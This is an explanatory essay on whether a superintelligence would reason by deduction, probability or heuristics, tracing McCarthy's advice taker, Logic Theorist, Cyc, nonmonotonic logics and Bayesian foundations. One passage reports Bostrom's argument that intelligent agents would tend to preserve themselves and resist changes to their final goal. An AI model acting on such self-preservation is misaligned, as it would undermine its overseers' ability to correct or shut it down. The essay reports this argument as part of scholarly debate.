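# Whether superintelligent systems would reason by formal logic or by heuristics

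## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Writers have disagreed for decades about how such a system would think. Some expect it to deduce its conclusions from axioms, as a mathematician does in a proof. Others expect it to calculate probabilities. Still others expect it to use search and rules of thumb that usually work, but to apply far more of them, and far faster, than a person could.

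In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the ablest people in nearly everything that takes intelligence, from creative scientific work to dealing with other people and judging wisely. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue could qualify, whether or not it was conscious. Because Bostrom defined superintelligence by its performance, the definition does not settle how such a system would reason.

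Earlier writers sometimes built part of an answer into the definition. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that would choose its actions by deducing, from formal statements of its situation and goal, that a course of action leads to the goal. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), they set aside a purely behavioural test of intelligence and called an entity intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, can answer a wide variety of questions from that model, can get more information when it needs to, and can carry out the tasks that its goals demand. They admitted that something might pass every behavioural test without being organised this way, but they still thought machines that manipulate facts were the most promising approach. However well it performed, a system with no model of the world would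 not meet their definition, though it could meet Bostrom's.

### One lost key, three ways of reasoning

Suppose that someone has lost a key, and that it is either in the house or in the car.

Formal logic, also called deduction, is reasoning by explicit rules that lead from true premises only to true conclusions. Suppose a woman has lost a key and believes it is in either the house or the car. She empties the car and doesn't find it, so she concludes that it is in the house. Her reasoning follows a rule of inference that leads from any two premises of the form "A or B" and "not B" to the conclusion "A", whatever A and B are about. The conclusion must be true if both premises are. But if a flatmate took the key to work this morning, her first premise is false, and so is her conclusion, even though the deduction is valid.

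Classical logic is also monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds more. So the owner can drop her conclusion only by giving up one of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contrasts this with everyday planning. A mathematical proof has to cover every contingency, but a person going to the airport reasonably ignores earthquakes, meteor strikes and often highway accidents, and changes the plan if one happens.

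Probabilistic inference means assigning degrees of belief to claims and revising them on evidence by the rules of probability. This time nobody has looked in the car. The owner starts with a belief of 0.7 that the key is in the house and 0.3 that it is in the car. She searches the house. If the key is there, a search like hers finds it 80% of the time. She finds nothing, and there are two ways in which that could have happened:

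- The key is in the house and she missed it: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
- The key is in the car, so that a search of the house had to fail: 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

Together these come to 0.44. The house accounts for 0.14 of that, so her new belief that the key is in the house is 0.14/0.44, or about 0.32. Her belief that it is in the car has risen from 0.3 to about 0.68, although she has not been near the car. A second failed search of the house, with an independent 80% chance of finding the key if it were there, would lower her belief in the house to about 0.09. More such failures would lower it further, but never to zero. It would reach zero only if a search that was certain to find the key in the house failed, and the calculation would then give the same result as deducing that the key is in the car because it is not in the house.

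Another search of the house has about a one in four chance of finding the key (0.32 × 0.8), while a search of the car has about a two in three chance, assuming she could not miss the key there. But the car may be three streets away in the rain, so she can't choose by probability alone. She needs the expected utility of each action, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

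A heuristic is a rule or learned habit that often gives a good answer with little effort but does not guarantee one. For example, the owner of a lost key might look first where she last found it, in the pocket of her winter coat. This takes ten seconds and involves no proof or numbers. If the pocket is empty, she needs another rule. A heuristic search combines several such rules to choose which possible solutions to examine first and which to ignore. She tries the coat, then the hook by the door, then the kitchen table. She ignores the freezer, which is usually the right choice.

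The three kinds of reasoning overlap. Looking in the coat works because people tend to leave keys in the same few places, and a careful probabilistic reasoner would use that same regularity. Even the 0.7 was most likely a rough guess. No rule of deduction required the owner to empty the car before doing anything else. She could fairly say that she did or didn't find her key by logic, depending on which part of the search she was asked about.

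### Four meanings of "reasons by logic"

The same ambiguity runs through arguments about machines. B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, tried to sort it out in a newsgroup post, *Logic and AI* (1991). The clarity logic brought had often impressed him, but he resisted the idea of intelligence as a logic machine. He traced this ambivalence to the different roles logic can play, and counted five. Robert Moore's survey *The Role Of Logic In Artificial Intelligence* lists three: a tool of analysis, a way of representing knowledge and reasoning with it, and a programming language. For a superintelligence, we need to separate four meanings.

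A machine may reach its conclusions by applying rules of inference, such as deriving "B" from "A" and "if A then B". If its premises are true, its conclusions will be true, but most of them will be useless. From "the key is not in the car" it can derive "the key is not in the car or the moon is made of cheese", and it could go on deriving such statements forever. Chandrasekaran therefore described the logic machine as having a second component, a goal-directed search that picks which correct thought to pursue next. McCarthy and Hayes made a similar division. Their proposed "reasoning program" looks for a strategy that it can prove will solve its problem, then executes it. The program needs information from which the solution follows, which they called the epistemological part of intelligence, and the ability to find the proof, which they called the heuristic part. So even a machine that reasons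 only by deduction would need something other than deduction to choose which deductions to make.

**The standard of correctness.** Logic can also be the standard for which conclusions are correct, however people reach them. A child who guesses that 17 × 24 is 408 is right by the rules of arithmetic, even though she didn't use them. McCarthy's later paper *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) separated the question of which rules permit legitimate conclusions from the question of how to search among possibilities, so that researchers could study the first alone. McCarthy also made the stronger claim that nobody will build a machine that reasons about a subject without a logical account of that subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim controversial. Many AI researchers see no need for such an account, and the products of machine learning typically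 have no discernible relation to logic. This objection counts against the claim that logic is needed to build the machine, but logic can still be used to judge the machine's conclusions. Probability theory can likewise serve as a standard for degrees of belief.

**The check on finished work.** Unlike a standard, which can exist without being applied, a check has to be carried out, which takes time, and it can fail a piece of work. Chandrasekaran illustrated it with his three-year-old daughter, who wanted ice cream. He had told her that there would be no dessert if she did not finish her spaghetti, and she had not finished it. She kept protesting, but she recognised that she had no answer to the argument. This kind of check does not depend on where the thought came from. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a machine called the "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". It does not look for strategies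 or proofs. It verifies the proof steps the experimenter gives it, and if they establish that it ought to do something, it does it. The closest equivalent in use today is a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Chandrasekaran doubted that such checking would extend far beyond deduction. For reasoning by default and best guess, he expected many patterns tied to particular tasks and few universal rules.

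An observer may use logic to predict what a machine will do, regardless of how the machine works inside. Chandrasekaran's example is the coin sorter in a vending machine. An observer can write down a theory relating a coin's diameter and weight to its type, and derive predictions from it. One theory might imply that the machine will classify a certain Brazilian coin as a dime, and a rival theory that it will classify it as a nickel. The observer manipulates propositions to get these predictions, but nobody supposes that the sorter does. With a more complicated machine, this approach may be the only practical one. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, pointed out that a chess-playing computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to predict its moves from its physics, and that people turn to physics mainly when the machine has broken down. An opponent does better to assume that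 the program is trying to win and work out which move would help it do so.

A single machine can be logical in some of these senses and not in others, and a traditional chess program is the clearest example. It chooses its moves by heuristics, searching several moves ahead, scoring each resulting position on features such as an extra knight or a safe king, and playing the move that leads to the best score. The score is an estimate, and a strong opponent may show it to be wrong. The standard of correctness is still logical, because the rules of chess determine for every position whether either side can force a win, even where no computer has worked out the answer. The check can be logical too. If the program reports a forced mate in three moves, a person can verify it by going through every possible reply. An opponent can also deduce the program's behaviour from outside, by reasoning that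 it is trying to win, that a particular move wins at once, and that it will therefore play that move.

The question concerns the steps that take a machine from a problem to an answer, and these can be guesswork even though the computer follows its instructions exactly. When a chess program adds up a score for a position, the addition is correct, but the weights are guesses about what makes a position strong, whether a person chose them or a learning process produced them. Chandrasekaran compared the relation between programs and intelligence to building, where statics and mechanics describe how bricks and steel behave under load, while architects think in terms of spaces to live in.

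Chandrasekaran thought much of the dispute over logic in AI came from people who took logic to be about a machine's internal reasoning steps. He had few objections to logic in its other roles. He preferred a machine that produces ideas by other means and then evaluates them against a large stock of patterns of justification, some universal and some very specific. Such a machine could reach rational results without following a rational procedure at every step. His view rules out a superintelligence whose every internal step follows logic, but it is compatible with several other kinds of logical superintelligence.

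### Neats and scruffies

In the 1970s Roger Schank, who studied how computers could process language, introduced the terms "neats" and "scruffies" for two kinds of AI researcher. Neats looked for a single formal framework, often logic, from which intelligent behaviour would follow, and wanted to prove things about their programs. Scruffies, including Schank by his own account, combined whatever methods got a program to work, and relied on testing rather than proof.

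The labels "neat" and "scruffy" do not match the three forms of reasoning exactly. A machine that only updated probabilities would be neat, though it would not reason by deduction. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Marvin Minsky (1990) saw the same temperament in people who built neural networks, which store information as numerical weights on connections. In his view, they and the logicians both wanted to explain intelligence from as few assumptions as possible, as physics explains nature, when they should have followed the example of biology. He objected that logical rules apply only when a case matches their conditions exactly, which leaves no room for near misses or analogies. Outside mathematics, he thought, a statement about all things of some kind means only that, in the present context, assuming it is likely to help with goals like the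 present one. "The key is in the house or the car" is a statement of this weaker sort, and it is usually good enough. Despite these objections, Minsky called the choice between the approaches a wrong question. He wanted systems that combined several kinds of representation and could switch to another when one got stuck.

How a machine reasons may also affect what it would try to do. McCarthy and Hayes's reasoning program stores its goals and beliefs as sentences in a formal language, and it takes actions that it can prove will achieve those goals. A machine made up of many learned habits need not contain any such sentences, and its designers might have to infer its goals, if it has any, from its behaviour. Bostrom (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012) took intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with almost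 any final goal would have reasons to preserve themselves and to keep that goal unchanged. He did not specify whether they would plan using proofs, probabilities or habits. His argument assumes an agent that has a final goal and plans for it with some consistency, and people who expect superintelligent systems to reason by heuristics disagree about whether those systems would be such agents.

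## Formal logic: the case for a deducing machine and its difficulties

The case for building a general intelligence as a deducing machine rests on three premises: people can write down what they know as sentences in a formal language, valid rules of inference preserve truth, and those rules apply to any subject. The same reasoning program could therefore be used for medicine and chess, provided someone supplies the sentences about each. A machine with enough true sentences could answer any question that those sentences settle. On this view, a superintelligence would be a faster machine of the same kind, with more sentences.

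In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) made an early and detailed case for a deducing machine. He proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store what it knew as sentences and deduce what to do. He argued for sentences by pointing to a weakness in existing learning programs. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weights it gave to features of a position and avoid repeating a move that had lost, but it could not discover a general principle of the game because it had no way to represent one. Language was the only way McCarthy knew to express abstractions, and he concluded that a program can learn something only if it can be told it.

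Sentences also have a practical advantage over commands. A list of commands works only in the right order and from the right starting state, but "the car is at home" means much the same whenever the machine receives it. The machine can also combine that sentence with anything it already knows. Someone could therefore improve the advice taker by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked. McCarthy said that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

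Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a deducing machine is possible. The argument that a general intelligence should work this way also assumes that somebody can supply the sentences, that the machine can find the useful deductions in a reasonable time, and that much of thinking consists of drawing out consequences. Most of the later dispute was about these further assumptions.

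### McCarthy's trip to the airport

In McCarthy's example, a man is sitting at his desk at home. His car is also at home, and he wants to go to the airport. McCarthy wrote sixteen premises for the advice taker. Some say where things are, such as at(I, desk), at(car, home) and at(airport, county). One says that "at" is transitive, so that whatever is at the desk is also at home if the desk is. Others say that the home is walkable and the county drivable, and that a person who goes somewhere is then there. The goal is a premise like any other: want(at(I, airport)). From these the program should reason roughly as follows:

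1. The desk and the car are both at home, and the home is walkable, so I can walk from the desk to the car.
2. If I do, I will be at the car.
3. The home and the airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable, so from the car I can drive to the airport.
4. If I do, I will be at the airport.
5. Walking to the car and then driving therefore leads from my present situation to one that I want.
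6. do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The last line is an order, and the program obeys it as soon as it has deduced it.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said that McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In the printed *Discussion of the Paper*, he objected that "walk to your car" could not possibly follow from the premises, because a taxi might be cheaper or the man might cancel his flight. The premises also left out the time, the distance and the speed of the car. McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as a way to think about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. He said the logic was supposed to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises.

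The taxi is a more serious problem than this reply suggests. Under McCarthy's final premise, the program should take the first step of any two-step plan that leads to something it wants. If someone adds the fact that a phone call brings a taxi, the program can validly deduce both that it should walk to the car and that it should phone for a taxi. The sixteen premises give it no basis for choosing between them. *Getting to the Airport*, by Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, returned to the example some forty years later and concluded that a plan is generally not a consequence of the problem. It is more like a solution to an equation. If an equation has the solutions 5 and 7, nobody can deduce from it that x is 5. In the planning methods the paper describes, the machine uses logic to establish that a plan would work, and any plan that passes this test is acceptable.

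Bar-Hillel's main objection was about relevance. A machine that can find its way around would have millions of facts in memory, and he asked how it would pick out the sixteen it needed. McCarthy sketched an answer, which he admitted was incomplete. The program would look under "want to be at the airport", then "want to be somewhere", then "want", and collect the rules at each level. He also said that any intelligence the advice taker had would lie in the procedures that choose premises, not in the routine that deduces from them. Bar-Hillel thought that sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones was orders of magnitude harder than proving theorems in logic. Lifschitz and colleagues conceded that AI researchers had about as little to say on this as they had in 1959, and they chose the premises for their own version by hand.

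### Logic Theorist and Wang's programs

Mathematics has few premises and everyone agrees on them, so relevance is a smaller problem there. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, calls it the first published example of automated theorem proving. Martin Davis had written a program to prove theorems about addition in 1954, but did not publish the results.

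The theorems belong to propositional logic, which covers how "and", "or", "not" and "if" combine whole statements. Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first tried to match the theorem to an axiom or an earlier theorem by substituting expressions for variables. If that failed, it looked for an earlier result of the form "if A then B" in which B matched its goal, and took A as its new goal. It could also link two implications into a chain. Theorem 2.01, for example, is "if p implies not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "p implies not-p" means "not-p or not-p". Substituting not-p for p in the axiom "if p or p, then p" therefore gives the theorem. Most proofs took more steps than this, and the program's methods were not guaranteed to find a proof.

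*Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reports that the 1956 version of the Logic Theorist did not run on a computer at the time. Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students carried out its instructions by hand. A revised version produced its first machine proof that August on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer and went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. When Moews repaired the 1956 code and ran it, it proved 40 of the 52. A teaching version from 1963 gave 33 correct proofs and a couple of questionable ones, partly because its author had coded the chaining rule wrongly. Such coding errors can produce faulty proofs even when the logical rules are valid.

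The logician Hao Wang took a different approach. In the summer of 1958 he wrote three programs for an IBM 704, and the first of them followed a systematic procedure that settles any statement in propositional logic. It works with lines of the form "left → right", which mean that if everything on the left is true, then something on the right is true. Each rule removes one "and", "or", "not" or "if". Theorem 2.45 says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. The program proves it like this:

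- Start with: not-(P or Q) → not-P.
- Move the negated statement across the arrow and drop its "not": → not-P, (P or Q).
- Do the same with not-P: P → (P or Q).
- Split the "or": P → P, Q.

P now appears on both sides, so the line must be true, and so must the theorem. If the program reaches a line with no connectives left and no letter on both sides, it has found a counterexample. The procedure always stops, and it does not depend on luck. The table compares some of the results reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) with those of Logic Theorist.

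| Task | Logic Theorist on the JOHNNIAC | Wang's program on the IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems of chapter two | 38 proofs | 52 proofs in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proof after 12 minutes | Proof after about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | No proof after 23 minutes | Proof after about 6 seconds |

Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics by estimating that an automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang proved it in less than a quarter of a second of computing time, and complained that they had compared heuristics with a particularly inefficient algorithm. He was right about these 52 theorems, because a program with an efficient procedure for settling every case has little use for methods that only usually work.

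However, both programs produced deductions and differed in how they searched for them, so the comparison does not set logic against heuristics. The two machines also differed in speed, and the programmers had different aims. Newell, Shaw and Simon offered Logic Theorist as a model of how people solve problems, and wanted proofs in the style of *Principia*. *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (Davis, 2011) points out that Wang's program took only the statements of the theorems and did not try to give proofs in that style. Wang granted that people would call the comparison unfair.

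His result also depended on how easy the problems were. Propositional logic has procedures that always finish, although every known one can take exponentially longer as statements get longer. Predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some", has no procedure that settles every statement. If a statement has no proof, a search for one may run forever, and there is no general way to tell that it will. Wang's third program still proved about 85% of the more than 150 theorems of this kind in *Principia* in about an hour, because all of them happen to fall within a part of predicate logic that a procedure can settle. Most problems in mathematics, and nearly all problems outside it, have no efficient general algorithm. Wang said that the value of partial strategies would be worth discussing once people reached such problems.

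### Where deduction runs into trouble

Wang's second program shows how fast deductions multiply. It built statements from basic symbols, tested them, and kept the theorems that passed his tests for triviality. In an hour it tested about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 theorems. Wang called the result disappointing because his tests were too crude and let too many trivial theorems through. Everyday knowledge has the same problem on a larger scale. Twenty facts can be joined by "and" into more than a million different true statements. If ten rules apply at each step, a proof of six steps is one of a million possible sequences. McCarthy anticipated this problem and warned that the advice taker should never apply its deduction routine to everything it knew at once.

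The man in McCarthy's example meets the frame problem, the need to specify what each action leaves unchanged, as soon as he walks to his car. The premises imply that the car is at home before he walks to it, but not that it is still there afterwards, so he cannot deduce that driving is possible. Someone has to add that walking does not move cars, and do the same for other facts that walking leaves unchanged, such as the amount of petrol in the tank. McCarthy and Hayes named the problem in their 1969 paper, after finding that they had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They noted that a domain with n actions and m changeable facts might need n times m such statements. Ten actions and fifty facts would need up to 500, almost all stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged. People seem to manage without the list because they assume that things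 stay as they were unless something changes them, but classical logic has no rule that permits this assumption.

Exceptions cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the machine knows that a car starts whenever someone turns the key. A man turns the key and the car does not start, because the battery is flat. The machine now holds two contradictory sentences, "the car starts" and "the car does not start". From the first it can validly derive "the car starts or the airport is in the kitchen". From that and the second it can derive that the airport is in the kitchen, using the same rule that let the woman conclude her key was in the house. In classical logic a single contradiction makes every sentence provable. The programmer can repair the rule about cars by adding "unless the battery is flat", but it also needs exceptions for an empty tank, a potato in the exhaust pipe and problems nobody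 has thought of yet.

The meaning of the symbols is also in question. When Bar-Hillel complained that being at a desk is not like being at home, McCarthy answered that "at" was only a convenient mnemonic. But if a programmer replaces "at" with R1, "desk" with c1 and "car" with c2, every deduction goes through as before, and the program concludes that it should go from c1 to c2. Nothing in the program connects c2 with the vehicle in the driveway. The English names make that connection only for the person reading them. A robot with a camera could make the connection if it could recognise the car, but few people could write down how they recognise their own car in the rain, which counts against the premise that people can write down what they know.

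### Minsky, Hayes and McDermott

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Minsky proposed that a mind stores stereotyped situations, such as a living room or a child's birthday party, in structures he called frames (unrelated to the frame problem). A frame has slots filled with default guesses, such as that the party has a cake, which the machine replaces when it learns better. In an appendix, Minsky attacked the whole logical approach. His main complaint was that logic is monotonic, meaning that a new axiom never removes a conclusion, so nobody can directly tell a logical system what it should not conclude. He also thought that the logicians' insistence on consistency, though useful in mathematics, had done great harm to research on how minds work.

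Hayes, McCarthy's co-author in 1969, answered the critics in *In Defence of Logic* (1977). He thought they had confused logic with one kind of program, the general-purpose theorem prover of the time, which searched blindly and often failed. Logic leaves open how a machine stores its knowledge and the order in which it uses that knowledge, but it gives an account of meaning by specifying how the world would have to be for a given sentence to be true. Someone who writes a frame for birthday parties with a slot for "cake" still has to say whether the slot means every party has a cake, most do, or this one does. Hayes argued that the rival notations mostly lacked an account of meaning. Two years later he argued that most of what frames express could be translated into ordinary logic.

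Hayes's reply is sound, but it defends logic only as a standard for what a machine's statements mean, which is a weaker claim than saying the machine should think by deducing. It also doesn't answer Minsky's point about defaults. Around 1980 several researchers, including McCarthy, tried to answer that point by changing the logic.

The result was a family of nonmonotonic logics, in which a new fact can make the reasoner withdraw an old conclusion. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, a rule can allow the machine to conclude that a car starts if nothing known contradicts this. When the machine learns about the flat battery, it withdraws the conclusion without contradiction. A similar rule deals with the frame problem by assuming that each fact keeps its value unless something changes it. Lifschitz and colleagues call this the commonsense law of inertia. They used it in their version of the airport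 problem, together with the default that a region is not walkable unless there is a reason to think it is. A program called the causal calculator then produced McCarthy's two-step plan. However, before using a default the machine has to check that nothing it knows contradicts the conclusion, and in a rich enough logic no procedure can always complete that check.

Defaults can also conflict. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published a small example that became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. The defaults are that a loaded gun normally stays loaded and a living person normally stays alive. People expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and Fred to die, which breaks the second default. But if the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, Fred lives and only the first default is broken. Because each outcome breaks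 one default, the leading nonmonotonic logics of the day, which had taken years to develop, could not conclude that Fred dies. Later logics can, for instance by requiring a cause for every change, since nothing in the example causes the gun to unload.

McDermott had spent much of his career on this programme, but he gave up on it in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) because he had come to reject its assumption that a substantial part of thinking is deduction. A mechanic who hears a click and blames the battery has found a good explanation, but the click does not entail a flat battery. A planner who chooses the car over the taxi has not deduced that choice either. McDermott considered the available defences, including the nonmonotonic logics, and found none of them adequate. He also rejected the idea that researchers could first write down what people know and work out later how a program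 would use it. He thought they had to write the programs. Unlike the objections about computing time, his would still apply to a faster computer, because speed does not make these inferences deductive.

McCarthy continued to work on the problem, and in his notes *The travel problem in FOL and Prolog* (1983) he listed what a better account of travel would have to cover, including obstacles, changing facts and the need to gather information on the way. He also wanted the program to postpone whatever it could, as experienced travellers do, and to prove only that it must book the flight now. In *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000), he still described an agent that decides what to do by inferring that an action suits its goals, though he said that reaching human level would require extensions to the way people use logic.

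### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that logical systems had failed because they contained too little knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a language based on predicate logic. A general rule can replace many separate sentences. With 10,000 kinds of living thing, it would take about 50 million sentences to cover every pair individually, stating that no mouse is a moose, no moose is a maple and so on. Cyc could instead use a single rule that two kinds do not overlap unless one is known to include the other.

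Lenat expected hand-coding to be only the first stage. He predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would start learning by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments, according to the summary of Yuxi Liu's history of the project that *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reproduces. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, or about 15,000 rules per person per year at nearly $7 each.

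Finding the useful deductions remained a problem for Cyc. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main difficulty. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat distinguished how a machine can draw the right conclusions at all, which he thought philosophers had answered with predicate logic, from how it can draw them quickly enough. To make Cyc faster, its engineers added many specialised reasoning modules, each with its own method for certain kinds of problem, so the largest logical system anyone has built by hand also relied on heuristics.

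Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was supposed to return suitable patients along with the chain of reasoning behind each match. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA and Goldman Sachs among the organisations that sought Cyc's help. It also quotes Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the project, who credits Cyc with techniques for representing context and reasoning at scale that other systems have since adopted.

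Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and shows no evidence of the general intelligence Lenat was after, and adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse. Because of that secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure came from the logic, how much from the hand-coding and how much from the engineering. Cyc does count against the hope that after a few decades of hand-coding the machine would be able to teach itself, but it is not evidence about systems that acquire their sentences in some other way.

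### Yudkowsky's 2008 posts

By the 2000s, few people who worried about superintelligence expected it to look like Cyc. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, explained in two blog posts of November 2008 why he did not. *The Nature of Logic* begins with systems that take in "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" and return "Socrates is mortal". Such systems had not produced general intelligence, and Yudkowsky noticed that some people blamed reason itself and concluded that AI needed emotions instead. He thought this was a mistake, because logic is a particular tool with a limited use, and its failure to produce a mind is weak evidence about rational thought in general.

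*Logical or Connectionist AI?* describes that use as moving from clear-cut events to compact general laws, and checking that a manipulation of those laws preserves truth. Yudkowsky did not think this was anywhere near the centre of a mathematical account of thinking. He mocked the older programs, many of them written in the programming language LISP, for their "suggestively named LISP tokens". A symbol called HUMAN seems to contain knowledge about humans, but as with McCarthy's "car", the reader supplies most of it. He also rejected the claim that neural networks must be the answer because logic had failed, pointing out that AI had many other methods and that nearly all of them are "not logical".

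Critics of AI-risk arguments, notably Richard Loosemore, have since charged that those arguments assume a "Canonical Logical AI". The posts show that Yudkowsky had rejected the theorem-proving machine as a route to general intelligence years earlier, though they do not settle what his arguments about goals assume. His own standard for ideal reasoning came from probability theory.

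## Probabilistic inference: the ideal reasoner and what it leaves out

McDermott's mechanic, who hears a click and blames the battery, does not make a valid deduction, but probability theory has a rule for what he does. Write P(H) for his degree of belief in a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) for his degree of belief in H once he has evidence E. Bayes' rule relates the two:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

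P(E) is the overall chance of the evidence, like the 0.44 for the failed search for the lost key. Suppose that 30% of cars that fail to start have a flat battery, and that 80% of those click but only 10% of the others do. The same calculation raises the mechanic's belief in a flat battery from a prior of 0.3 to about 0.77 when he hears a click. He then tries the headlights, and they shine brightly. If that happens with 5% of flat batteries and 90% of other faults, whether or not the car clicks, his belief falls to 0.16. He has dropped a conclusion after learning something new, without contradicting himself or giving up a premise. Researchers invented nonmonotonic logics to allow this.

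The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman argued in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that probability was enough, and that AI could do without the new logics and other schemes for handling uncertainty, such as fuzzy logic, that it had accumulated. Many of his colleagues had rejected probability because they took it to be a frequency. Under that interpretation, it makes little sense to assign a probability to a particular car having a flat battery, since it either has one or it doesn't. Cheeseman took a probability to measure how strongly someone should believe a proposition given their evidence, so it could apply to any proposition. He also thought that default rules, such as "a car starts when someone turns the key", make more sense as claims about probability than as rules of logic.

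### Cox's theorem and the Dutch book

If degrees of belief are not frequencies, they need some other reason to obey the rules of probability. The physicist Richard Cox offered one in 1946. He began with conditions that he thought any sensible measure of plausibility should meet:

- The plausibility of a statement is a single real number.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.
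- Two ways of working out the plausibility of the same statement give the same answer.

Under the last condition, the plausibility of "A and B and C" must be the same whether someone joins A to B first or B to C first. Cox showed that very few rules for combining plausibilities meet this requirement, and that all of them become multiplication after a change of scale. A similar argument shows that the plausibilities of A and "not A" must add up to 1. Anyone who accepts the conditions therefore ends up using probability, perhaps on an unusual scale.

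Critics dispute the first condition because a single number hides the difference between ignorance and balanced evidence. Someone may give heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin she has tossed a thousand times and for a bent coin she has never seen. Some rival theories use a range of numbers instead. The proof also needs assumptions that Cox did not state. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a plausibility measure on a finite set of possibilities. It meets Cox's conditions as usually stated, but no rescaling turns it into a probability.

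The other standard argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, is about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the woman who lost her key is sure that it is either in the house or in the car, but believes to degree 0.7 that it is in the house and to degree 0.5 that it is in the car. If she treats these numbers as fair prices, she will pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the key is in the house, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it is in the car. She spends £1.20 and gets back £1, so she loses 20p wherever the key is. If her two degrees of belief added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit by buying both tickets from her. Someone who bets this way will accept a Dutch book if and only if her degrees of belief break the rules of probability.

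She could refuse to bet, or she could offer to buy the first ticket at 60p but sell it only at 80p, in which case no single number describes her belief. The argument works only if she has one price at which she would either buy or sell, and judges each bet without regard to the others she holds. Its defenders reply that the bets only reveal an inconsistency, because she is valuing a guaranteed £1 at £1.20. The example also covers only beliefs held at one time. David Lewis devised a further argument, with bets placed before and after the evidence comes in, to show that she should revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

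A more serious difficulty is that the bookmaker may know logical facts that the reasoner doesn't. Suppose the reasoner has never tried to factor 391, and she pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if 391 is prime. Because 391 is 17 × 23, the ticket was already worthless when she bought it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense by knowing just one logical fact that the other person doesn't, so a reasoner would have to know every logical fact to be safe.

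### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Bayes' rule also leaves the choice of prior open. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, predicts the next item in a sequence of 0s and 1s:

1. Take every possible program for some fixed general-purpose computer, with no limit on length.
2. Give a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
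3. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the data seen so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 1 next, and of those that print 0 next. The two totals give the odds.

Suppose the data are 01010101. A 20-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 30-bit program prints "01" four times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so between these two the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program drops out. This is Bayes' rule with a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length. The data have probability 1 under a program that fits them and 0 under one that doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Solomonoff's method with predicting as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error. If some program can find the pattern in the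 data, the method will eventually predict about as well.

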